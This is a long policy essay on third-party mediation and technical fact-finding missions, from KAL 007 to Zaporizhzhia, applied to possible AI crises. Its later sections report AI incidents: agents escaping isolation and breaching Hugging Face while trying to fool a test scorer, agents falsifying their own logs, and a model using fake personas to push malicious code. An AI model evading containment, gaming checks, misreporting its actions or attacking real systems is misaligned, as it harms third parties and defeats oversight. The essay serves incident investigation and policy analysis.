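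The evidence on who should mediate is mixed. Frazier and Dixon's *Third-Party Intermediaries and Negotiated Settlements, 1946–2000* (2006) compared states, coalitions and intergovernmental organisations such as the UN, and found that mediation can raise the chance of a settlement. Beardsley's *The Mediation Dilemma* (2011) found that intergovernmental organisations, and several mediators working at once, do relatively poorly at securing long-term peace. He thought the prospects were best when a single third party mediates between parties who can wait, which they usually can't in a fast-moving crisis.

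### The trouble with comparing crises

Mediators do not go to crises at random, and this can make them look much more or much less effective than they are. In a hypothetical set of 100 crises, half are hard and half are easy. Without a mediator, 20% of the hard ones and 70% of the easy ones end in a settlement. A mediator raises either rate by ten percentage points.

If mediators go to 40 of the hard crises and 10 of the easy ones, they settle 20 of their 50, or 40%. The crises without a mediator settle 60% of the time, because most of them were easy. Comparing the two groups would therefore suggest that mediators do harm. If mediators instead go to 10 hard crises and 40 easy ones, they settle 70%, against 30% for the rest. That 40-point gap is four times the mediators' real effect.

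Both kinds of selection happen. A 1984 study by Jonathan Wilkenfeld and Michael Brecher, the founders of the crisis project, found that the UN was most active in the gravest crises between 1945 and 1975. That would make the UN look less effective than it was. But governments also tend to accept a mediator once they want to settle, as several of the Cold War cases suggest, and this makes mediators look more effective than they are.

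Statisticians can partly correct for the fact that mediators don't enter crises at random. Savun's method first estimates which crises attract a mediator and then allows for that in estimating success. It needs a factor that affects whether a mediator gets involved but not how well the mediator does, which is hard to find. Savun found that a well-informed mediator was about 90 times as likely to step in as an ignorant one, so the selection is strong. Fey and Ramsay's preferred estimates compare different phases of the same dispute, which removes the effect of anything about the dispute that stays constant. They can't remove the effect of things that change along the way, such as one side running out of money just as it agrees to see an envoy.

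Very few of these crises also set two nuclear-armed great powers against each other, so the averages come mostly from crises involving smaller states that a larger one could pressure. No statistical method can correct for this.

### The negotiation experiments

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the experimenter decides who gets a mediator. Wilkenfeld and colleagues ran such an experiment with 212 undergraduates at the University of Maryland and reported it in the same 2003 article as their crisis statistics. Fey and Ramsay describe the set-up in detail.

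The scenario was loosely based on a 1981 border dispute between Ecuador and Peru. One student played each country, and they negotiated through a computer. A game could end in a return to the position before the crisis, a ceasefire, all-out war or something in between. The students' scores depended on the outcome and on how long and how severe the crisis had been, so delay lowered their scores. Each student had private information about his or her own payoffs.

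Some pairs negotiated alone. Others had a facilitator, a research assistant who could pass messages and act as a sounding board but could not see the private payoffs. The remaining pairs had a manipulative mediator, also a research assistant, who could change the payoffs through what the game called sanctions, foreign aid and arms sales.

Pairs of students with either a facilitating or a manipulative mediator were more likely to reach an agreement than pairs without a mediator. Only the manipulative mediator shortened the crisis and improved the students' scores. Facilitation may have lowered the average score, perhaps because students settled for worse terms or took longer to agree.

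If the experimenters divided the students evenly, each condition had about 35 pairs, enough to detect only a large effect. The students were not answerable to an army or a parliament, and nobody would die if they failed. But the mediators were research assistants, and an experienced diplomat might have done better with the same limited powers.

The experiment only partly supports Fey and Ramsay's theorem. They count it in their favour because the facilitator did not improve scores, but the facilitator did produce more agreements, which a mediator who adds nothing should not do.

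### Where the three kinds of evidence agree and clash

Mediators with leverage produce quick agreements, according to both crisis statistics and laboratory studies, and this is consistent with theory. A Secretary-General has no leverage over Washington or Beijing, so the useful question is how much a mediator can achieve without it.

The findings conflict most clearly on facilitation. Under Fey and Ramsay's theorem, a mere go-between has no effect, yet facilitators produced more agreements in the laboratory and were associated with lower tension in the crisis data. Selection could explain the crisis data, because facilitators may be invited mainly by governments that already want to make peace, but it can't explain the laboratory results. A better explanation is that the theorem compares the best results that perfectly rational governments could reach with and without help. Real people often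 miss agreements that are open to them, and somebody who asks the right question can help them find one. The theorem is a good reason not to expect a go-between to overcome bluffing, but it doesn't show that go-betweens are useless.

It is doubtful how much of this would carry over to Washington and Beijing. Some of the benefit in the crisis data surely came from getting people to talk who otherwise would not have, and two governments with a working line can already talk to each other.

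The theory of mediator bias goes further than the evidence. Kydd's argument applies only to the task of warning a government that its rival will fight. Savun's results suggest that mediators with close ties do better, but those ties bring knowledge and leverage as well as partiality, so partiality may not be the reason. Zhou dealt with Hammarskjöld, who had no ties to Peking, but Hammarskjöld was not trying to convince him that America would attack. The safest reading is that a neutral official should leave warnings about a rival's resolve to somebody else and concentrate on proposals and facts.

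In the models, independent evidence is the most important thing a neutral mediator can bring, but the statistics on its effect are the weakest. In the SHERFACS data, the odds that a dispute would end were about 70% higher when third parties sent observers or fact-finders, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. The category also combines single investigations with months of ceasefire monitoring, so it can't show whether one accurate, timely report would have changed a government's mind.

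## International technical missions and how fast they got access

International officials have several times tried to establish technical facts while rival powers argued about them. They always needed the consent of whoever controlled the site, which took anywhere from days to months. The records of these missions show in more detail than statistics can how governments respond to outside evidence.

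### Korean Air Lines flight 007

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean Boeing 747 near the island of Sakhalin, killing all 269 people on board. The airliner, flying from New York to Seoul, had strayed about 360 miles off course and crossed Soviet territory twice. The United States announced the same day that the Soviet Union had deliberately attacked it. The Soviet Union did not admit until 6 September that its pilot had shot the plane down, and then claimed that the United States had sent it to spy. The two governments disagreed about why the airliner was there and whether the Soviets knew it was a civilian plane.

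In 1983, ten governments drafted a Security Council resolution asking the Secretary-General to investigate the South Korean passenger aircraft incident and report within 14 days. The draft got nine votes on 12 September, the minimum needed to pass, but the Soviet Union vetoed it, according to *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)*, Martynov's (1992) review of the Russian foreign ministry's files.

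Four days later, the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency in Montreal, approved the idea. No member of the council has a veto, and it told ICAO's own secretary general to investigate. Moscow instructed its delegates to reject any ICAO inquiry, even a purely technical one. It argued that the Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty, leaves the investigation of an accident to the country where it happens. This was a defensible reading of the treaty, but it would have put the government that had fired the missiles in charge of the investigation.

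Moscow did invite ICAO's head, Yves Lambert, to visit from 11 to 17 November. Soviet officials showed him some of their findings and complained that the United States, Japan and South Korea were holding back information. By then Soviet divers had brought up the airliner's flight recorders. In December the defence minister and the head of the KGB advised the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, to keep them secret, because the recordings did not clearly support the claim that the airliner was spying and the West could use them too. They added that Soviet ships were still pretending to search in order to mislead the Americans and Japanese.

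ICAO sent its report to council members on 6 December. Without the recorders, the report could only offer hypotheses about how the crew might have strayed by mistake. Members reacted calmly, and according to Martynov the Soviet mission credited this partly to Lambert's visit. In March 1984 the council condemned the use of force by 20 votes to 2, with 9 abstentions, but dropped American wording on Soviet responsibility and compensation. The missing evidence had left room for doubt, and the council's president told a Soviet official that many developing countries thought there was some truth in Moscow's version.

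After the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin began releasing the files. The Moscow Times reported in *Koreans, Japanese Want More From KAL Data* that Korean officials complained they had received a transcript but not the recorder itself. Late in 1992 Yeltsin gave Seoul the recorders' armoured containers and a copy of the voice tape, but not the original tapes. On 18 December the ICAO council reopened the inquiry with a team of about six people, some of them part-time (ICAO, 1993). On 8 January 1993 Russia handed over the original tapes in Paris, in front of the press and officials from the other three countries.

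A decision made a decade earlier helped the work start quickly. In 1983 ICAO's council had chosen France to examine any evidence that turned up, because France had the technical skill and no known connection with the shooting, according to Sayle's *Closing the File on Flight 007* (1993). French technicians began decoding the tapes three days after the handover, and experts from the United States, Russia, Japan and South Korea took part.

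The team had to show that nobody in Moscow had doctored the tapes. According to ICAO, they examined the full length of the voice tape and found one splice, the maker's own join, with both ends cut at precisely 45 degrees. The edges had mineral deposits from seawater, and damage at the start of the tape matched the inside of its container. The team then compared the recordings with tapes held by air traffic control in Anchorage and Tokyo and by Soviet military command centres. The National Research Council of Canada played back the Soviet military tapes in Ottawa. To pass this comparison, a forger would have had to make all the recordings agree to the second.

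The tapes embarrassed both governments. ICAO concluded that the crew had flown almost the whole way on a fixed compass heading without noticing, one of the hypotheses in the 1983 report, so there was no sign of a spying mission. The tapes also showed that the Soviet commanders had assumed the target was an RC-135, an American reconnaissance aircraft, which contradicted the American claim that they had knowingly destroyed an airliner. But nobody had tried to call the aircraft by radio. Doubts remained about what it was, but it was about to leave Soviet airspace, and the commanders did not make what ICAO called "exhaustive efforts" to identify it.

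Even in 1993, with the Cold War over, the governments could not agree on the report's conclusions. UKREP ICAO's *Fact Finding Investigation into Shooting Down of Korean Airlines Boeing 747* (1993), a telegram from Britain's representative in Montreal, describes the council's meeting of 14 June. All four countries accepted the factual and analytical parts of the report, but Russia and South Korea each objected to different conclusions, so the council published it without endorsing it.

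These findings might have been valuable in the autumn of 1983, when each government was accusing the other of a deliberate crime and the Able Archer exercise was weeks away. But Moscow held the recorders and had said publicly that its pilots had tried to contact the airliner. It had little reason to hand over proof that they had never used the radio, even though the same tapes undermined Washington's account.

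ICAO's rule changes did not depend on settling who was at fault. Countries amended the procedures for intercepting civil aircraft, and in 1986 the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union set up direct links between their air traffic controllers in the North Pacific.

### Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing until the evening of the 28th, after monitors in Sweden had picked up the radiation. No treaty required it to warn its neighbours or let anyone in.

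After the Chernobyl explosion, the Soviet Union invited Hans Blix, the Swedish head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Blix and two colleagues were in Moscow on 5 May and flew over the wrecked reactor by helicopter on 8 May, twelve days after the explosion. Back in Vienna the next day, he announced that the Soviets would supply daily radiation readings from seven stations along their western border. The readings would go to national authorities but not to the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Gaining Control at Chernobyl, Panel Says*. The secrecy probably made the arrangement easier for Moscow to accept, and governments worried about fallout still got the data.

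From 25 to 29 August, Soviet specialists explained the accident to foreign experts in Vienna. *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (Gittus, 1986) describes an audience so large that some had to watch on closed-circuit television. The Soviets were franker than many Western visitors expected, but they blamed the reactor's operators for almost everything and played down a serious design flaw that could briefly raise the reactor's power when the control rods were inserted to shut it down. The IAEA's advisers accepted much of this account in 1986 and had to revise their view in 1992.

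On 26 September, five months after the explosion, a special session of the IAEA's member states adopted two conventions, one on early notification and one on assistance. The notification convention needed only three states to agree to be bound, so it came into force on 27 October, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It requires any state that has an accident whose radiation might cross a border to tell the IAEA and the countries at risk "forthwith", the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported.

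The quick agreement came with a limited duty to report. During the negotiations, the great powers reportedly opposed any duty to report fallout from nuclear weapons tests, though they would accept one for military reactors, even aboard submarines (Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl's Legacy*). The final text makes reporting accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary.

Chernobyl was much easier for an international official to handle than flight 007. Nobody had accused Moscow of an attack, so the facts could embarrass the Soviet government but could not show that it had committed one. Governments with reactors also wanted to restore public confidence in nuclear power, and Blix could truthfully tell them that a frank account would help. A runaway AI system whose operator admits the accident would be more like Chernobyl. Once the victim suspects that the accident is a cover story, the case becomes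 much more like flight 007.

The notification convention requires states to warn of an accident, but it gives the IAEA no right to visit the site, and it works only if a government admits that something has happened. In the autumn of 2017, monitors across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. The measurements pointed to the southern Urals, but Russia denied being the source, and no state ever reported an accident.

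### The Secretary-General's chemical weapons investigators

The UN has one standing procedure that lets the Secretary-General send technical investigators without the Security Council's approval. It grew out of an American accusation that the Soviet Union and its allies had used toxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. The General Assembly asked for an investigation in 1980, but the experts never got into any of the three countries and reached no firm conclusion.

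In 1982 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to list experts and laboratories that he could call on. In 1987 it asked him to investigate any allegation of chemical or biological weapons use that a member state brought to him, and the Security Council endorsed this the following year. Under this arrangement, called the Secretary-General's Mechanism, governments now nominate several hundred experts and dozens of laboratories, which continue their normal work until the UN needs them.

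The early missions in the war between Iran and Iraq were largely improvised. Iran complained to the UN on 3 November 1983. Pérez de Cuéllar sent four specialists on his own authority, and they reached Iran on 13 March 1984, more than four months later. He published their report 13 days after they arrived. Iran wanted the investigators, so the delay was mostly in New York rather than in getting into the country.

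The 1984 report did not name Iraq, but the specialists who went in 1986 did, and the Security Council's president then condemned Iraq's use of chemical weapons. Iraq kept using them, and in March 1988 it killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with gas at Halabja. The investigators had got the facts right, but several powerful governments did not want Iraq to lose the war, and Iraq faced no sanctions for the attacks until well afterward.

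In Syria, the mechanism for an investigation was in place from the start. On 20 March 2013 the Syrian government asked the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, to investigate an attack the day before at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo, which it blamed on rebels. Britain and France asked him to investigate other sites where they suspected the government of attacks. Ban accepted both requests, but Syria refused to let the team visit anywhere except Khan al-Assal, and the dispute lasted until the end of July. Åke Sellström, the Swedish scientist leading the mission, arrived in Damascus on 18 August, 152 days after the attack. Fighting kept the team from reaching Khan al-Assal.

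Three days after the inspectors arrived, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area in the suburbs of Damascus, killing hundreds of people. The inspectors were staying in a hotel a few miles away. The government agreed on 25 August to let them in, and they went the next day, although snipers fired at their vehicles. American officials had complained that shelling would have destroyed the evidence by then, but the team found sarin in the soil, on rocket fragments and in survivors' blood. Two Syrian officials observed as the team divided its samples among laboratories in Finland, Germany, Sweden and Switzerland. Ban published the findings on 16 September.

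Sellström's mandate was to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, not who had used them. But his report gave the direction from which some of the rockets had come, and outsiders drew lines on a map back to a Syrian army base. Other analysts later argued that one type of rocket could not have flown that far. Russia called the report one-sided and continued to blame the rebels.

The inspectors' presence probably affected the crisis more than their report did. The United States was preparing to bomb Syria, and Ban asked for time to let the team finish. The British government, which wanted to join in, promised Parliament another vote before acting and referred to the inspectors' forthcoming findings in its motion, but Parliament rejected the motion on 29 August. President Obama decided to consult Congress on 31 August, the day the team left. The threat of bombing ended on 14 September,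 when the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons, two days before the report came out. The inspectors had given governments that were unsure about bombing a respectable reason to wait, as Thant's appeal had done for Kennedy, but they did not supply the terms of the agreement.

The Security Council later set up a body to say who was responsible. In October 2017 it blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun, and within weeks Russia vetoed its renewal. An office that attributes attacks is more useful to the accuser, and it may not survive naming a permanent member or one of its allies.

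### The inspectors at Zaporizhzhia

Russian troops captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe, on 4 March 2022. The IAEA already had the right to inspect nuclear material in Ukraine, but it now needed safe passage from two armies. The governments argued for months about the route. Ukraine would not accept a visit through Russian-held territory, because that might look like recognition of the occupation. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, led a team across the front line on 1 September, after weeks of shelling around the plant. The agency has kept a small, rotating team there ever since.

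The first report came out five days later. It described the damage without identifying who had caused it and called for a protected zone around the plant. The two governments never agreed on one. Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026) notes that each side still routinely accuses the other of endangering the plant.

Inspectors who live at the site may still not be able to see all of it. In July 2023 Ukraine alleged that Russia had put explosives on the roofs of two reactor buildings. The inspectors were a short walk away, but Russia took about a month to let them up. They found no explosives there, which was useful to know, but the alarm had long passed by then.

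The agency has done better with a smaller task, arranging local ceasefires so that crews can repair the power lines to the Zaporizhzhia plant. The reactors are shut down, but their fuel still needs cooling, and the pumps need outside electricity. When fighting cuts the lines, diesel generators take over. In October 2025, after the plant had run on generators for almost four weeks, the IAEA arranged a ceasefire for repairs. A seventh was in place by September 2026, to allow demining and repairs, and Grossi told his board that both sides had "engaged constructively", according to World Nuclear News' *Local ceasefire in place for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026).

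On 25 November 2026 the Zaporizhzhia plant lost its last outside power line, its 28th loss of external power during the war. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reported two days later that the agency was trying to arrange a ninth truce. The truce took effect on 5 December, and an IAEA team watched the repairs, according to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026). By then the plant had run on generators for ten days. On 1 December it told the IAEA that it had received 100 tonnes of diesel, reportedly the first delivery since March.

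These truces stop the fighting only along a few miles of power line. Neither army has to admit that it cut the line or trust the other's account of the repairs, since an outage soon shows whether the repairs have worked. Russia and Ukraine have accepted nine of these truces without agreeing on who keeps causing the damage. The danger the reactors pose to both countries must make it easier for them to agree.

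### How long access took

Days in the table run from the event, except for Iran in 1984, where they run from Iran's complaint to the UN. "Findings" means the first substantial public or official account of what happened.

| Mission | Basis | Whose consent | Days to access | Days to findings | Missing or withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flight 007, 1983 | ICAO council vote | Soviet Union | 71 | 96 | Flight recorders, military tapes |
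| Flight 007, reopened | ICAO council vote | Russia | 9 years 4 months | 9 years 9 months | Little |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Invitation | Soviet Union | 12 | 121 | The design flaw |
| Iran, 1984 | Secretary-General's own authority | Iran | 131 | 144 | Iraqi records |
| Khan al-Assal, 2013 | Secretary-General's Mechanism | Syria | 152, to Damascus only | 268 | The site itself |
| Ghouta, 2013 | Secretary-General's Mechanism | Syria and local rebels | 5 | 26 | Syrian military records |
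| Zaporizhzhia, 2022 | IAEA mission | Ukraine and Russia | 181 | 186 | Parts of the plant |

Standing agreements did not reliably speed up access. Blix reached Chernobyl in 12 days on an invitation alone, while the team for Khan al-Assal had a mechanism, a roster and a written request from the host government and still waited five months. The Ghouta mission was the only one in the table to get access within a week, and its inspectors were already in Damascus for another reason when the attack happened. This matters for a mediator planning for an AI crisis that lasts days.

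Advance preparation helped most after a government had agreed to cooperate. France could start on the tapes within three days because ICAO had chosen it in 1983. Sellström's samples went to laboratories whose methods chemical weapons specialists already accepted, so the argument afterwards was mainly about who had fired the rockets. Agreeing on the laboratory beforehand also gives an accused government one less thing to dispute while it stalls.

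Agreed facts rarely calmed the parties by themselves. Chernobyl is the strongest example of facts helping, but the governments there were not disputing blame for an attack. Findings did not deter Iraq, and Moscow and Washington bargained over Syria without waiting for the report. In the airliner case, the decisive facts came a decade late. Still, missing or disbelieved facts can do harm, and a mission visibly at work gives a hesitant leader a reason to wait. That reason seems to be what a neutral technical office can most realistically offer in the first days.

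### What carries over to software

In an AI crisis the main evidence would be logs, the records computers keep of what they and their users did. Someone who controls the machine can edit a log without leaving a mark, so there is no direct equivalent of the French technicians' physical checks for signs such as salt deposits.

The best substitute is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single character in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the contents. A frontier developer could compute a hash of its logs every hour and send it to a neutral office, which would hold nothing secret until an incident. The developer could then hand over the logs, and the office would recompute the hashes. Any later editing would show up as a mismatch. If each hash also covered the previous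 one, nobody could quietly replace one hour's logs without redoing all the later hashes.

The method works only if developers start before the crisis. It also shows only that the logs have not changed since the developer sent the hash, not that they were accurate or complete to begin with. To check that, investigators would need ICAO's other method, comparing records that different people hold. Moscow could hide the flight recorders because there was only one set, but a cyberattack leaves traces on the victim's network and often with internet providers and cloud companies in other countries. A government that wanted to fake its own logs could not alter all of those records.

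Routine deletion is a more common danger than forgery. In a lawsuit over flight 007, American government lawyers said that the air force had already destroyed its radar tapes from King Salmon, Alaska. A Pentagon spokesman said the service normally reused such tapes after 24 to 30 hours. Computer systems also overwrite old logs automatically, some within days. A request to preserve evidence would therefore have to go out almost at once, long before any government had agreed to an inspection. Preserving evidence is a much smaller concession than granting access, and an accused government that refused would look bad.

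A copy of the voice tape did not satisfy Seoul in 1992, but an exact copy of an AI system's log is as good as the original, and a matching hash proves that the copy is exact. Experts from both sides could then examine identical files without fighting over custody. Investigators could also rerun the AI system under the conditions of the incident, as the ICAO team did with the flight in a Seoul simulator in June 1993, at South Korea's suggestion. They would need access to the same version of the model, and many runs, because AI systems often respond differently to the same input.

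Private ownership would make this harder. Boeing and Litton, which made the airliner and its navigation system, met ICAO's team in 1993 and answered technical questions. They had little to fear from Moscow learning how a 747 worked. A frontier AI developer may be the only party that understands its system, and may also have the most to lose if the system was at fault. It would also own model weights that the rival government would want. The Paris laboratory, where experts from all four countries watched the decoding, is a partial solution, but an AI version would have to prevent any of them from leaving with a copy of the weights.

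## AI incidents and simulated AI crises

Investigators have reconstructed several AI incidents from the logs of companies and government laboratories. Three are well documented: the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, a British government test that went wrong the same month, and an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. None became a confrontation between states, but they show how long people went without knowing what had happened. A mediator would have to work during that time.

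### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, could exploit flaws in software. It ran the models as tens of thousands of agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other.

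Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that 30% to 40% of the test's target programs cannot be broken in the intended way, which the test's designers had not planned. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them used an improvised message board to help each other, and about 700 joined an attack that compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

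OpenAI had warnings weeks before the breach, Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alarm led staff to the test, and they decided not to stop it. A week later the agents' traffic knocked out an internal server, and engineers found that agents had taken control of it. After repairs, the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI later admitted that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the agents' messages meant.

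Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by an autonomous AI system running on an unknown model. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. On 19 July an alarm about different activity, inside OpenAI's own network, prompted its staff to investigate. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July.

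For several days, the victim knew that an AI system had attacked it but not whose, and the operator did not know that its system had attacked anyone. Suppose the victim had been a Chinese ministry, and on 17 July Beijing had asked Washington whether an American AI was responsible. OpenAI would have told the White House in good faith that it knew of nothing. The White House would have passed on a sincere but false denial, which would have looked like a lie when the truth came out three or four days later. A mediator who had carried the denial would have shared the blame.

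The companies made the connection by comparing records that each held separately, as ICAO did with the Korean airliner's tapes. They needed only some credentials, a server name and one day of contact between technicians willing to be frank. A rival government might give a neutral office a short list of such details more readily than its full logs.

### Who investigated, and on whose terms

OpenAI held transcripts of its agents' actions, and Hugging Face held a log of more than 17,000 events on its side. OpenAI invited two American organisations that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three investigators arrived on 29 July, 18 days after the intrusion began. Only two of the UN missions, Blix's to Chernobyl and the one to Ghouta, gained access sooner.

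OpenAI set narrow terms for the investigation. It chose the seven questions and the dates the investigators could cover, and it could redact anything not already public. The investigators spent six days on site over three visits. They could not run the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had shut it down. They also did not examine the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. They took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing.

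Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that a harsh report might have discouraged companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on LessWrong, a web forum, denied that *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* was independent at all, and wanted the kind of access that US transport accident investigators get. That criticism seems right about the terms of the investigation but a little harsh on the result, since the investigators contradicted their host on an important point.

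The accounts differ on motive. OpenAI said in July that its models had broken in to get the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's own technical account, published the same day, 26 August, still described an attempt to find or steal solutions. Both August accounts rely on the written reasoning that the models produce as they work, and crisis investigators have never had evidence quite like it. ICAO, for example, had to infer what Soviet commanders thought from what they said over the radio.

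A rival government would want to know whether a person had intended the attack. The agents' reasoning can't fully answer that. Their instructions help, and the investigators established that nearly all the agents had started with ordinary test tasks. The model's training matters too, because a developer could train a system to behave aggressively without ever telling it to. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI redacted some of the detail about how it had trained and used the research model. Nobody suspected a worse motive in this case, but in a dispute with Beijing, the Chinese side would notice those redactions first.

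A neutral office would face two more problems in any case of this size. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues analysed them with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack on a small scale. The model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious submission as something harmless. They could not rule out that it had misled them. Hugging Face's problem was that the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data, because their safety filters can't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai on its own computers. An international office would need an analyst model that both Washington and Beijing trusted, and there is none at present.

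The agents had also experimented with falsifying their own records, and in about 7% of the transcripts the log misstated what an agent had done. Every example the investigators found was small and easy to spot, and according to Greenblatt (2026) the agents were only rarely trying to deceive people rather than the scorer. This is still a serious weakness in any plan to secure logs with hashes, because a hash would protect a false entry as well as a true one. Investigators would need separate records for comparison, preferably ones the AI system cannot reach.

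### A British test that reached strangers

In late July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was running a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions that agents took against real people or organisations, across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

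In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project and invented people to push for its approval. A maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no harm from the runs, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were alert.

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within an hour. AISI went public on 4 August. It had the logs because it had run the test. It investigated the incident itself and planned an outside review by METR.

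The operator here was AISI, an arm of the British government, so London could not have told an angry foreign government that a private company had been careless, as Washington could have in the Hugging Face case. If the target had been a project that a Chinese agency relied on, Beijing would have had accurate evidence that a British state body had sent a hacking system against it with the safeguards off.

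The obvious defence was that the model thought it was playing a game. In August, AISI called the evidence on this mixed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then tested this defence by replaying the scenario in simulation, observing the model's actions and asking it about the limits of its task. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly. A model's own account of its beliefs is therefore poor evidence of intent, even when nobody has tampered with it.

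Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) was published on 23 October, the same day as AISI's findings, and counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. AISI (2026) described the two analyses as independent, and they agree on the main facts. However, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported a remaining dispute over whether newer models behaved better in the replays because their training had improved or because they were better at recognising a test. AISI and Anthropic were on good terms and neither was threatening the other, but after 90 days they still disagreed about what the behaviour meant.

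Some incidents take much longer to come to light. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests, after a contractor's mistake left the models connected to the internet. The earliest intrusion dated from April. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

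Anthropic had found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed a batch that turned up in August and contained a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's agreement with METR for an outside investigation was broader than OpenAI's. It gave METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, and let Anthropic employees share confidential information.

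A delay of seven months could be awkward between rivals, because the company or its government could choose when to confess and the victim would surely wonder why it chose that moment.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude, its AI model. It spent about ten days working out how far the activity went, closing accounts and warning victims, and it published its findings on 13 November. It concluded with high confidence that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

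Anthropic held the logs and ran the investigation. The targets had their own records, but nobody published a combined account. Several security researchers complained that Anthropic had released none of the technical traces they needed to check its findings. Anthropic also did not publish its evidence for linking the accounts to the Chinese state, and Beijing rejected the accusation. There is still no agreed account, and there probably never will be unless both governments let an outside body examine the evidence.

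Nobody thought that Claude had attacked thirty organisations by accident, but people disputed who had given the orders, and Claude's transcripts were only indirect evidence of that.

This was the only one of the three incidents in which an American party accused the Chinese state. It caused very little alarm because governments expect to be spied on, Anthropic had closed the accounts weeks before it went public, and nobody faced a deadline.

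| | Hugging Face, 2026 | British test, 2026 | Espionage, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | About 2 to 4 days for the victim, 8 for the operator | 3 days | Start date unpublished |
| Public disclosure | Victim 5 days, operator 10 days | 10 days | About 2 months after detection |
| Fullest account | 46 days, motive disputed | 90 days, partly disputed | No agreed account |
| Who held the logs | OpenAI and Hugging Face | AISI | Anthropic, and each target |
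| Who investigated | Both companies, METR, Redwood Research | AISI and Anthropic | Anthropic |
| How they judged intent | The agents' written reasoning | Reasoning, replays, direct questions | Unpublished evidence about the account holders |

Days run from the first hostile act, except where the table gives another starting point.

Two other episodes came closer to a crisis. The victim of the OpenAI model's break-in to Australian servers was a government, but a friendly one. The false intelligence report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026 came closest, because American forces were already preparing to act on it. Logs, hashes and visiting engineers would not have helped in that case, because there was no attack to investigate.

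### Crises in simulation

No AI crisis between great powers has run its course, so researchers simulate them. The most elaborate recent study is *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026 by Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

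Both players moved at the same time each turn. Each assessed the situation, predicted what the other would do, and then chose a public signal and an actual move, which did not have to match. The moves came from a ladder that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also built in accidents, which could push a move further up the ladder than the player had chosen.

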